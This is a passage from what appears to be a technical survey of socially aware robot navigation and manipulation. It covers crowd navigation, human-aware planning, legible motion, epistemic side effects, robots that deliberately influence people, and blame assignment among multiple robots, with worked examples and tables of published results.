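However, the recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot and walked through it. Biswas and colleagues allowed for this by having ORCA's robot make the whole velocity change needed to avoid a collision, instead of half, but it still tended to react too late. On a real street, many of the people counted in the collision column would have stepped aside. The test therefore shows how much each method relies on pedestrians to avoid collisions, but not how often a robot using it would hit them.

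### The freezing robot problem

If it is risky to rely on pedestrians to make way, a robot could plan as though they won't. But once a crowd is complicated enough, such a planner classes every path as unsafe and the robot stops, as Trautman and Krause (2010) described in *Unfreezing the robot*.

One cause is that a robot's predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose its prediction of each person's position can be off by up to 0.2 m to either side for every second it looks ahead. Five seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a band 2 m wide. Three people walking side by side would then appear to block a hall 6 m wide, even though there is plenty of room between them.

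In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that better prediction of people's movements, which several groups have tried, isn't enough. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of each person's path leaves no gap for it. The robot then goes all the way round them, even if they would gladly have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot trying to make way for people hit the wall. Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that even a single person close by can make such a robot stop or swerve unnecessarily.

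Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, present a method that doesn't require pedestrians to do anything. Their robot predicts where it might freeze or get in people's way, and steers around that zone before reaching it. They report up to 50% more successful runs and over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios. These are their best cases, and the method works only if the robot has somewhere else to go.

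### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's own solution was to predict everyone's path at once, including the robot's. Write $f^R$ for the robot's path and $f^1, \dots, f^n$ for other people's. The probability of a whole set of paths is proportional to

$$\psi(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\; p(f^R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f^i)$$

Each $p$ gives the probability of one path on its own, based on how that person or robot has moved so far and where it seems to be heading. The factor $\psi$ lowers the probability of any set in which two of them come close. It multiplies together, for every pair and every time step, the term

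$$1 - \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{2h^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts. The robot finds the most probable set of paths, takes the first step of its own path in that set, and then repeats the calculation with new observations.

Suppose a couple is walking towards a robot. On their own, they would go straight on with probability 0.8 and move apart with probability 0.2. The robot, on its own, would go straight on with probability 0.9 and go round them with probability 0.1. If both the couple and the robot go straight on, $\psi$ is 0.01. Otherwise it is close to 1.

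| Robot | Couple | Separate probabilities | $\psi$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Straight on | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Straight on | Move apart | 0.9 × 0.2 | 1 | **0.18** |
| Round them | Straight on | 0.1 × 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Round them | Move apart | 0.1 × 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |

A planner that predicts the couple's path before choosing the robot's will predict that they walk straight on, so it routes the robot around them. If it predicts both paths together, it predicts that the couple will move apart, and the robot keeps going.

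The robot's 0.9 is in effect a measure of its preference for going straight. If it were below 0.8, the robot would go round in the most probable set. This number therefore determines who gives way, much as a caring coefficient would, although it looks like an ordinary part of a forecast.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot had to travel 6 m through the crowd between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. It made 488 runs over about three months, some with one of several planners and others with a person steering by remote control. The best planner expected people to cooperate and estimated which food counter each person was heading for. It did about as well as the human operators at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved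 unsafely more than three times as often, and a widely used reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

This is strong evidence that a robot in a dense crowd has to rely on some cooperation. But the conditions favoured cooperation. Signs at the doors warned of a robot, and an operator stayed within a few metres of it, which probably affected how people behaved. People also had to notice the robot to cooperate with it. At first it was a camera three feet up with a laptop on top, and diners hardly noticed it in denser crowds. People responded well after the team built it up to about the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

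Joint prediction requires people to notice the robot, work out where it is going and be able to move. A diner with a tray can usually do that, but someone who is blind, using a wheelchair or looking at a phone may not. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes its predictions of people are correct and that this is presumably untrue. Frequent replanning limits the damage from an error but can't undo a step that has already brought the robot too close.

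The calculation is also enormous. If each of seven agents can move in eight directions over 20 time steps, there are $8^{140}$ combinations. Mavrogiannis and colleagues report that a million samples consistently gave unsafe and inefficient paths. Efficient methods can find a good answer, but none guarantees the best one. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) keeps the joint prediction but learns it from recordings of pedestrians, aiming for more natural paths.

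### SACSoN: leaving people's paths as they were

Hirose and colleagues wanted a robot that doesn't change what people do. They define disturbance as the difference between how a person acts and how they would have acted if the robot had not intruded into their space, and they call this difference *counterfactual perturbation*.

In training, however, they compare the robot with one that stops where it is and gives way, not with an absent one. At each of the next $N$ steps, let $\hat{h}_i$ be the person's predicted position if the robot carries out its plan, and $\hat{h}_i^{gw}$ their predicted position if it stops. The penalty is

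$$J_{cp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\hat{h}_i^{gw} - \hat{h}_i\right)^2$$

If the robot's plan pushes someone 0.2 m off course at every step, the penalty is 0.04, and at 0.4 m it is 0.16. Because the penalty squares the distance, the robot should prefer several small disturbances to one large one.

As with the inaction baselines, a robot that has stopped in a doorway is not penalised for staying there. Hirose and colleagues mention that the principle could extend to an absent robot, but they chose a stationary one because it was simpler.

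The data for predicting how people react to a robot came from cameras and a laser scanner mounted on the base of a robot vacuum cleaner, which drove itself around five office environments in three university buildings. It recorded more than 4,000 encounters with people over 75 hours and about 58 km of driving.

Half the data came from a robot with an added reward for getting close to pedestrians. This was reasonable, since a robot that kept its distance would have recorded few reactions, but it exposed people in those offices to more intrusion in order to make later robots less intrusive. The intrusion was probably mild, because in a trial with five participants the extra reward reduced the robot's average distance from a person from 2.67 m to 2.43 m.

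**Training.** A first neural network learned to predict a person's next eight positions from their past path, the robot's past path and the robot's planned path. Half of its training examples came from the recordings and half from a social forces simulation. Hirose and colleagues then fixed this network and used it to train the robot's policy:

1. The policy looks at recent camera images and a picture of the goal, and proposes its next eight movements.
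2. The first network predicts the person's path given those movements, and again given a robot that stays put.
3. The difference between the two predictions gives $J_{cp}$, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce it.

The full objective also includes a personal-space cost and the usual terms for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles. It gives perturbation a weight of 10 and personal space a weight of 100. Training considers only the nearest moving pedestrian. Once trained, the policy works directly from the images, without detecting people or predicting their paths.

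The main baseline was ExAug, the navigation system SACSoN builds on, which has neither of SACSoN's two social terms. Another policy was trained with SACSoN's objective, but only on the half of the data in which the robot did not seek people out. Each policy drove a real robot 15 times over distances of 13 to 38 m, while pedestrians walked around it on request.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collisions with people | Collisions with objects | Time in personal space (s) |
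|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExAug | 80% | 20 | 6 | 85.2 |
| SACSoN, ordinary data | 67% | 8 | 11 | 84.9 |
| SACSoN, data rich in encounters | 100% | 1 | 2 | 57.6 |

Collisions with people fell from 20 to 1, a large improvement, and the robot did its job no worse. The data seem to have mattered about as much as the objective. With ordinary data, the social terms prevented 12 collisions but hardly reduced the time the robot spent in people's personal space, and it got stuck more often.

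The experiment doesn't show how much minimising counterfactual perturbation contributed, because ExAug also lacks the personal-space cost, which has the larger weight. Testing a version with only the personal-space cost would have separated the two effects. The experiment also measured collisions and closeness but not how far people strayed from the paths they would have taken, which the method is meant to minimise.

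Hirose and colleagues also asked 17 people, most of them students, to walk around the robot under each of the three policies without knowing which was running. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 4 on four questions, and the full version of SACSoN scored best on all four. The researchers acknowledge that their robot has learned only simple courtesies, and that neither the data nor the method covers groups.

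### Should people ever have to move for a robot?

The cafeteria robot does well because people make room for it, whereas SACSoN's training penalises a robot when they do. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) is closer to SACSoN's approach. It defines a socially aware robot as one that should minimise disturbance and, in a conflict, may have to give up part of its own task.

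Biswas and colleagues built their benchmark on the assumption that a robot should not change people's paths, but they also describe where this assumption fails. In a wide atrium full of people, a robot would be rude to cut across the flow. In a supermarket aisle, though, someone may be walking down the middle only because nobody else is there. If they move over to let the robot pass, both are showing ordinary good manners. A robot that treats this as harm will wait at the end of the aisle, where it may block somebody else.

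They also think priority matters. A robot carrying laundry through a hospital should keep clear of nurses, patients on trolleys and people who find detours difficult, such as wheelchair users. But shoppers can reasonably be expected to move for a robot carrying emergency medicine through a shopping mall.

The experience of Moder and colleagues shows the danger of negotiating too freely. Their earlier planner predicted how people would respond to each possible path, and nothing stopped it from exploiting those responses, even when people had to make large detours. The new version assumes that each person has a destination and penalises the robot by

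$$\sum_{k} \left\lVert \bar{S}_T^k - S_T^k \right\rVert$$

where $S_T^k$ is where person $k$ is expected to be at the end of the planning period, given the robot's plan, and $\bar{S}_T^k$ is where they would be if the prediction took no account of it. They describe the aim as a balance, since a robot that expects too much room is unsafe and one that expects none may freeze.

Counting only the final position can change the penalty. Suppose someone moves 0.3 m aside for three of eight steps, then returns to their line without losing time. SACSoN's penalty is $3 \times 0.09 / 8$, or about 0.034. The penalty used by Moder and colleagues is zero, because the person still ends up where they were going. This seems closer to how people treat one another in a corridor, but the penalty would also be zero if someone had to step off a kerb and back on again.

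The experiments don't settle the disagreement, because they didn't test the two approaches against each other. The cafeteria study compared a cooperative robot with uncooperative ones and measured safety and efficiency, not how much the diners had to move. SACSoN's baseline didn't account for people at all. A robot in a busy building will probably have to negotiate with people sometimes, and the harder problem is telling who can easily step aside.

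### How researchers measure disturbance

Biswas and colleagues describe an ideal test in which a robot makes thousands of journeys through real crowds and everyone who meets it rates the experience. Because this is impractical, researchers use substitutes, each of which fails to measure something.

Simulations with artificial pedestrians are easy to run and repeat, but the pedestrians behave only as the programmer modelled them. In some tests, every agent runs the same algorithm as the robot, which favours algorithms that rely on cooperation. Recordings of real people avoid this problem, but the recorded people can't respond to the robot. Moder and colleagues remove one person from a recording, give the robot that person's start and destination, and let it find a way through the rest of the crowd.

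Besides collisions, *SocNavBench* records the distance to the closest pedestrian and the *time to collision*, which is how long the robot and a pedestrian would take to collide if both kept their present speed and direction. A shorter distance does not always mean a shorter time to collision. A robot that follows 1 m behind a group at the same speed will never hit them, so its time to collision is set to the maximum of 10 seconds. A robot that is 3 m from someone and closing at 1.5 m per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds, and that person will probably change course.

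Both measures are guesses about disturbance. Neither can record a person turning aside, or the delay that spreads when one person stops and those behind have to stop too. Biswas and colleagues planned to add pedestrians who react to an imminent collision, so that they could count changes of route and measure how far people deviate. This would again require a model of how people react.

User studies ask people directly, as Hirose and colleagues did by collecting ratings. But unlike bystanders, the volunteers know a robot is coming and have agreed to meet it. A study with one person at a time also can't show how a robot affects a crowd.

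### Working at the same table

Robot arms raise similar problems, with the added one that the robot and the person may want the same object. Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, built 37 simulated tasks, most of them on a tabletop, in which an animated person is active nearby. The person may

- show by their actions what the robot should do
- complete part of the job themselves
- interrupt by picking up or inspecting something the robot needs
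- do unrelated work close by

They trained four kinds of policy on 11,100 demonstrations and tested each on 100 episodes per task. For comparison, they ran two hand-written programs that receive the exact positions of objects. Only one of these also receives information about the person. Success requires finishing the task without touching the person. The last column is calculated from the others.

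| Policy | Success | Collided with the person | Average closest distance | Collisions per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with information about the person | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 0 |
| Program without it | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 0.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | **19%** | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 1.1 |
| ACT | 10% | **10.2%** | **13.3 cm** | 1.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 1.9 |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 3.6 |

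Of the four learned policies, $\pi_0$, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, succeeded most often. It also hit the person about twice as often as ACT, a simpler policy that imitates demonstrations, so a buyer who looked only at success rates would choose the less safe of the two. SmolVLA had the fewest successes and the most collisions, so skill and safety don't simply trade off. Per completed task, $\pi_0$ and ACT were almost equally dangerous. That may be the fairer comparison if a robot has to keep trying until the job is done.

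The program without information about the person succeeded 97% of the time when the person was doing unrelated work nearby, but almost never when the person interrupted. Most of its collisions must have happened in tasks where the robot and the person were working with the same things. Recognising that someone had just picked up the bin was harder here than keeping a distance from someone nearby, which was fairly easy.

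Training on examples with people in them helped a little. When Zhou and colleagues trained ACT separately for each task, its average success around people rose from 10% to 15%, and its performance when working alone stayed about the same. They also tested one family of tasks, emptying a bin, on a real robot arm, with 30 trials per setting. When the person did part of the job, success rose from 13% to 33%. When the person interrupted, the robot failed every time, with or without the extra training.

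The simulated people follow scripts and do not adapt to the robot. Zhou and colleagues warn that safety in their simulation is not evidence that the robot would be safe in use. Their measures also leave out people's comfort and whether the robot waits when it should.

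## How can a planner allow for what people nearby expect and believe?

A robot that never bumps into anyone can still take the drill that somebody was about to use. To avoid this, it has to plan its whole task around other people's tasks, not just its next few metres of movement. *Human-aware planning* predicts what people nearby will do, schedules the robot's actions around theirs, and counts the inconvenience to them as part of the cost of each plan. A simple version gives a plan the cost

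$$T + wW + cK$$

where $T$ is the time at which the robot finishes, $W$ is how long people wait for it, and $K$ is how many times somebody has to change their plans. The weights $w$ and $c$ set how much waiting and changes of plan count.

Suppose a robot shares a drill with a carpenter called Maya. The robot has 6 minutes of drilling and 3 minutes of sanding to do, and it predicts that Maya will need the drill from minute 4 to minute 9. The last column shows what happens if she comes for the drill at minute 1 instead and the robot keeps to its schedule.

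| Robot's schedule | Robot finishes (min) | Maya waits (min) | Cost with $w = 2$ | Maya waits if she comes early (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill, then sand | 9 | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Drill until minute 4, sand while she drills, then finish drilling | 11 | 0 | **11** | 3 |
| Sand, wait until she has finished, then drill | 15 | 0 | 15 | **0** |

The robot shares the drill if $w$ is above 1, because sharing takes it 2 extra minutes and saves Maya 2. Leaving all the drilling until last is the only schedule that doesn't make her wait if the prediction is wrong, even though it looks wasteful. If Maya paints a shelf instead of waiting, her waiting time is zero, so without the term $cK$ the planner would not count the disruption.

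Fixed rules are an alternative to prediction. Klassen and colleagues' 2022 planning paper mentions research on *social laws*, which restrict what agents may do and when, so that they don't block each other's plans. If a rule says nobody may keep the drill for more than five minutes, the planner doesn't have to predict what Maya will do that day, but the rule also applies when nobody else wants the drill.

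### Plans that leave other people's goals within reach

Klassen and colleagues' own method requires information about what other people might want to do, but not about when they will act. It uses *symbolic planning*, in which a list of true facts describes the world, each action adds or removes facts, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The agent finishes its plan before somebody else acts.

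The designer supplies a list $H$ of goals $G$ that other agents $i$ might have. Every goal must be achievable at the start. The score of a plan is

$$\sum_{(G,i) \in H} w(G,i)\; \mathbf{1}\big[\text{agent } i \text{ can no longer reach } G\big]$$

where the term in bold is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If each weight is the probability that this agent and goal come next, the plan with the lowest score gives the next agent the best chance of still being able to reach its goal.

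To find this plan, the planner first reaches the robot's goal and then handles each goal on the list in turn. It can either find actions with which the other agent would reach that goal, which adds no penalty, or skip the goal and add its weight to the total penalty. After each goal, it resets the world to the state in which the robot left it. The complete solution with the lowest total penalty therefore starts with the robot plan that blocks the least.

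In the main example, a robot truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. Driving straight to a factory stops a beaver from reaching a tree or some wood and a raccoon from reaching a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, which is enough to save two of these three goals. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by its original route. A second kind of score counts disrupted plans like this one, even when the goal is still achievable.

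Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the truck problem and on versions of three standard planning problems. The totals below are summed from their results on ten test cases and exclude two copies with extra irrelevant objects.

| What the planner minimises | Goals blocked, out of 27 | Plans disrupted, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching its own goal | 6 | 40 |
| Number of facts changed | 4 | 33 |
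| Goals blocked | **1** | not reported |
| Plans disrupted | not reported | **11** |

Minimising change helped only a little, and in one case it blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable. This supports the complaint that a small change can matter a lot to someone else. Ordinary planning took about half a second per case, while preserving goals took 14 to 97 seconds.

A goal counts as preserved if it is still possible, even if reaching it now takes a hundred steps instead of one. Klassen and colleagues suggest adding costs to correct this. They acknowledge that their method accounts for only the next goal, leaves out people who act at the same time, and may disrupt goals that nobody listed.

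### Motion and plans that people can read

People who can see a robot adjust to what they think it will do next. *Legible* motion lets an observer work out the robot's intention quickly and confidently. *Predictable* motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the intention. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, write the difference as

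$$\text{legible: } \max_{\text{path}} P(\text{intention} \mid \text{path}) \qquad \text{predictable: } \max_{\text{path}} P(\text{path} \mid \text{intention})$$

Suppose a robot is going to the left-hand one of two neighbouring doors. A straight line is predictable, but for the first few metres it looks much like the path to the other door. Curving left early takes longer but shows which door the robot is heading for.

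*Explicability* is predictability applied to a whole task. An explicable plan matches what an observer expects the robot to do, given what the observer knows. If a robot knows the lift is broken and heads for the ramp, a colleague who doesn't know may think it is lost and stop it. Going to the lift first would be explicable but pointless. A sign saying the lift is broken would change the colleague's expectation instead.

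Most research on legible motion assumes that people are watching. Goyal and colleagues model a pedestrian's belief that the robot has intention $g$ as

$$P(g \mid \text{path}) = \frac{e^{-C(\text{path},\,g)/\lambda}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-C(\text{path},\,g')/\lambda}}$$

where $C$ is lower when the path fits the intention better, and $\lambda$ is higher when the pedestrian is less attentive. If a path has a cost of 1 for passing on the left and 3 for passing on the right, an attentive person with $\lambda = 1$ is 88% sure that the robot will pass on the left. With $\lambda = 10$, they are only 55% sure. A larger swerve that raises the cost for the right to 7 would make the distracted person 65% sure, so exaggerated movement might help people who are barely paying attention.

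This was tested in a laboratory hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long. In the first study, 45 people walked back and forth to put stickers on easels at each end while a robot drove the other way. Each person met the robot under five control methods, in varying order. Competence and discomfort are ratings out of 9. The next column gives how long before their closest point the person and robot had settled on paths that would keep their centres at least 0.8 m apart. The last column gives the robot's share of the avoidance.

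| What the robot signals | Competence | Discomfort | Settled before passing (s) | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passing side that is already emerging | **5.75** | 2.52 | **1.63** | **23%** |
| The side the person seems less likely to take | 5.66 | **2.30** | 1.16 | 19% |
| A side chosen at random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Which end of the hallway it is going to | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |

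Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, which makes sense because a robot in a hallway can only be going to the other end. People need to know which side to pass on. All three methods that signalled a side made people walk more smoothly, as measured by their average acceleration. Even signalling a random side helped, although about half of those passes went against the side people usually took.

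However, a robot that moves aside early gives people more room as well as more information, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. Participants also reported no difference between the methods in how easily they could tell "where the robot wants to go", perhaps because the question seems to be about the robot's destination.

In the second study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They reported twice as much mental demand as the first group, 8.6 compared with 4.1 on a 21-point scale, and walked at 0.96 m per second instead of 1.11. Each person experienced three of the five methods. People settled on a side 2.35 seconds before passing when the robot reinforced the emerging side, 1.78 seconds when it signalled the side they seemed less likely to take, and 0.81 seconds when it signalled nothing. They also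 walked significantly more smoothly when the robot reinforced the emerging side than when it gave no signal.

Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones but found no evidence of this. Distracted people also rated all three methods about equally. Legible motion does seem to benefit their movement, but the researchers chose the timing measure after collecting the data, and the distraction was mild enough that 91% of participants answered every question correctly. The participants came from a university and had average ages of 22 and 24, so the results may not apply to older people or those with poor eyesight.

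### Side effects on what people believe

Legible motion is meant to give people true beliefs, but an ordinary action can accidentally mislead them. Suppose a robot picks up the car keys to dust the shelf underneath. Someone sees this, assumes the car is about to leave, and takes the bus. The robot has damaged nothing and will put the keys back in a minute.

Klassen and colleagues (2023) sort such epistemic side effects into false beliefs, ignorance and harmful true beliefs. A belief can become false without changing. For example, if an agent eats the cake in your fridge while you are out, you will still expect cake after dinner. A true belief can be harmful when combined with a false one. Suppose Bob wrongly believes that the shopping mall is closed and that it is safe to visit. His virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, so he goes and catches a disease that is spreading there.

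A robot can't see a false belief the way it can see a broken vase. In a talk about their work, Klassen and colleagues give the example of a driver who is told to "turn right", wrongly assumes the speaker has checked for cyclists, and hits one.

Their remedy extends the considerate reward that an agent receives when it finishes its task:

$$\alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}\big[V(h, s')\big]$$

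The new element is $h$, everything the person has observed so far. A person's prospects depend on the state of the kitchen and on what they have seen, because what they have seen determines where they look. If the plates are in the left cupboard, someone who watched the robot put them there will find them sooner than someone who didn't.

The test used a simulated kitchen where the person can't watch the robot or see into closed cupboards. The robot uses utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, then leaves. The table shows how much reward the person loses because of what the robot did.

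| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot considers what the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants dishes and searches both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person wants utensils and searches both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person wants dishes and searches only one cupboard | can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard reveals expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

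If a robot plans as if the person sees everything, it knocks over the sign, because such a person would notice the water anyway. It also leaves the cupboard open, and the person eats the food without realising it has expired. The new method avoids both problems with one or two extra steps.

The trade-off is closer with the cupboards. Putting everything back takes the robot 4 extra steps. The robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting dishes or utensils, so leaving everything in the first cupboard would lose the person 3.5 points on average. With a caring coefficient of 1, as in the earlier kitchen tests, the robot wouldn't put everything back, but Klassen and colleagues used 4.01.

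These experiments are preliminary. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand and gave them to the robot. In practice, a robot would have to guess what people know and how they search. The method also penalises a false belief only if it makes the person worse off by their own reward function, so a harmless deception incurs no penalty. Keeping people's beliefs unchanged wouldn't solve this, because people should change their minds when the world changes. Klassen and colleagues call for more realistic models of belief, since people forget things and fail to draw conclusions. They suggest that language models might be able to predict what someone would believe in a given situation.

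### Should a robot steer people on purpose?

A planner that can predict how people will respond can also choose actions to get the response it wants. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, did this for self-driving cars. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the reward $R_H$ of a human driver. The car then chooses its own actions $u_R$ to solve

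$$\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(x,\, u_R,\, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x,u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

where $x$ is the present state, $R_R$ is the car's reward and $u_H^*$ is the driver's best response. The resulting car merges in front of people to make them slow down and blocks two lanes to move them into a third. At a junction, it backs up slightly to get the other driver to go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres, and a user study suggested that the car could produce the changes it wanted.

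The best argument for steering other drivers is that a car affects them whether or not its planner takes this into account. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, accept that treating drivers as moving obstacles is physically safe, but say it makes a car defensive and hard to understand. A car that always waits for a large gap before merging may hold up everyone behind it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the influencing behaviour as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer".

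The opposing view is that making someone brake or change lanes is a side effect to minimise. A driver forced into the third lane can still reach their exit, but Klassen and colleagues' second score would count the disruption to their plan. The formula uses the driver's reward only to predict what the driver will do, so if merging saves the car 5 seconds and delays the driver by 2, the delay counts against merging only if $R_R$ includes it. But minimising every change to people's paths, as SACSoN's training does, would also discourage the car from backing up at the junction, even though the other driver probably benefits.

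*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) shows that a robot can learn to steer people without a model of what they want. In a game of tag, 22 people hid on the edge of a circle and a virtual robot tried to reach them. The robot started each round in the upper half, so people who hid there were easier to catch. It observed only its own position, actions and rewards. Over 15,000 rounds, it caught people 37% more often than an earlier method that assumes everyone reacts in the same way. In the last 1,000 rounds, it also got people to hide in the upper half significantly more often than the earlier method did.

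The method succeeded, but the result also supports the case against steering. The players were trying to escape, and the robot led them to places where they were easier to catch. Its designers had not told it to influence anyone. It did so because that earned more reward.

People may also not respond as the robot expects. If a car pulls out because it predicts that another driver will brake, and the driver doesn't, there may be no time to correct the mistake. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, let a robot exploit its influence only while it has a safe way out. Their method, SLIDE, learns a value for each state:

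$$V(x) = \max\Big\{g(x),\; \min\big\{l(x),\; \min_{u_R} \max_{u_H} V(x')\big\}\Big\}$$

Here $g$ is above 0 if the robot has collided with the person, $l$ is 0 or below if it has reached its target, and $x'$ is the next state. If $V$ is 0 or below, the robot can reach its target without a collision, even if the person makes the worst move the planner allows for. A fully cautious planner allows for every move the person could physically make, whereas SLIDE allows only for those that a learned model predicts are reasonably likely, given what the robot plans to do.

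In the simulated test, a robot arm and a human arm reach for mugs and bottles on the same table. The simulated person normally switches to the other kind of object if the robot seems to be going for the same kind. Each row of results covers 1,000 trials.

| Robot | Simulated person | Collisions | Task completed | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cautious | switches as usual | **1.4%** | 97.0% | 2.6 |
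| Predicts the person but ignores its own influence | switches as usual | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 |
| SLIDE | switches as usual | 1.9% | **98.1%** | **1.9** |
| SLIDE | never switches | 1.8% | **98.1%** | 2.0 |
| SLIDE | always goes for the robot's object | 3.8% | 96.2% | **1.9** |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the robot that ignored its own influence, with only four more collisions in 1,000 trials, which could be chance. A stubborn person caused no extra trouble, because the robot tried to influence them and chose another object when that failed. But collisions doubled when the person kept going for whichever object the robot seemed to be targeting. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the fully cautious controller when predictions start to fail. They didn't test that controller with either kind of person, so it is unclear how many of these collisions came from the robot relying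 on its influence.

Their measures also leave out what the person gave up. If someone wanted a bottle and settled for a mug, that counts as a success as long as nobody collided. The hallway study gives some indication of how people feel about this. People walked about equally smoothly whether the robot kept to a random side or left them the side they seemed to prefer, but they found the first robot less competent and more uncomfortable to be around.

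## What if several agents cause the harm together?

Suppose two warehouse robots each carry a wide shelf through a corridor. People can squeeze past one robot but not past both. Neither robot does any harm alone, so a designer who tests them separately will find nothing to fix.

Methods designed for one agent can fail here. If each robot trains alone, an impact penalty never discourages it from using the corridor, because one robot can't block the corridor. If the robots train together and each receives the whole penalty, each still has to predict what the other will do. Suppose blocking the corridor loses each robot 10 points and taking a detour loses it 3. Each robot should then take the detour only if the other uses the corridor. If each expects the other to take the detour, they block the corridor. If each expects the other to use the corridor, both take the detour, although one detour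 would have been enough.

An inaction baseline has the same fault here as with the two delivery robots at the wheelchair ramp. If three robots block the corridor, removing any one of them leaves it blocked, so none of them is penalised.

### Dividing the blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, present an algorithm called RECON that turns a joint penalty into a separate penalty for each robot:

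1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty $R_N(s)$ for the situations these plans lead to.
3. For each robot, the algorithm changes only what that robot controls and what matters to the side effect, such as the size of its shelf. It finds the change that would reduce the joint penalty most, and uses the reduction to set the robot's share of the blame.
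4. Each robot plans again with its share as a penalty. The task still comes first, as in the slack method for a single agent.

The share of robot $i$ is

$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\, R_N(s), \qquad b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big)$$

where $R_N^*$ is the highest possible joint penalty, $s'$ ranges over the changes that robot $i$ could have made, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

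Suppose the blocked corridor has a joint penalty of 10, the maximum. Robot A could carry a small shelf instead, which would reduce the penalty to 0. Robot B could only switch to a medium shelf, which would reduce it to 6.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest joint penalty it could achieve | 0 | 6 |
| $b_i$ | ½(10 + 10) = 10 | ½(10 + 4) = 7 |
| Share of the blame | 10/17 × 10 = 5.9 | 7/17 × 10 = 4.1 |

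If both robots replan, both may avoid the corridor when only one needs to. In their main comparison, Rustagi and Saisubramanian let only the most-blamed half of the robots replan. In this example, A would look for another way to do its job and B would keep its original plan.

Because $R_N^*$ appears in every $b_i$, every robot gets some of the blame. This helps with three robots in the corridor. None can clear it alone, so each has a $b_i$ of 5 and receives a third of the penalty instead of nothing. But the same term brings the shares closer together when the side effect is mild. If the joint penalty is only 2, and A could remove all of it while B could remove none, their shares are 1.1 and 0.9.

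The penalty also depends only on the robot's own state, which in the warehouse test includes its position and shelf but not where the other robots are. This lets each robot plan separately, but A may then avoid the corridor even when no other robot is using it.

### Testing blame assignment

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated three kinds of team:

- underwater robots that can damage coral if several carry chemical samples close to it
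- kitchen robots that have to keep soup ingredients away from smelly bins
- warehouse robots that carry large shelves through corridors people also use

RECON left a lower joint penalty than the other methods in all three tasks, with varying numbers of robots. With 100 robots, it took about 4 minutes for the underwater task and 12 minutes for the warehouse task, but almost three and a half hours for the kitchen task.

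The simulated harm was probably easier to handle than that of two robots blocking a corridor that neither could block alone. For robots of one kind, the penalty was proportional to $\log(\alpha N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of robots involved and $\alpha$ is positive. This makes sense for large groups, since an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. But as printed, the formula gives one robot at least half the penalty of two, which doesn't fit the paper's assumption that robots do little or no harm alone.

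The researchers also ran two small wheeled robots in a laboratory, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The comparison methods included Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reward, adapted for robots that act at the same time.

| Method | Share of states with a side effect |
|---|---|
| Task only | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% |
| RECON, extended to unfamiliar situations | **10.3%** |

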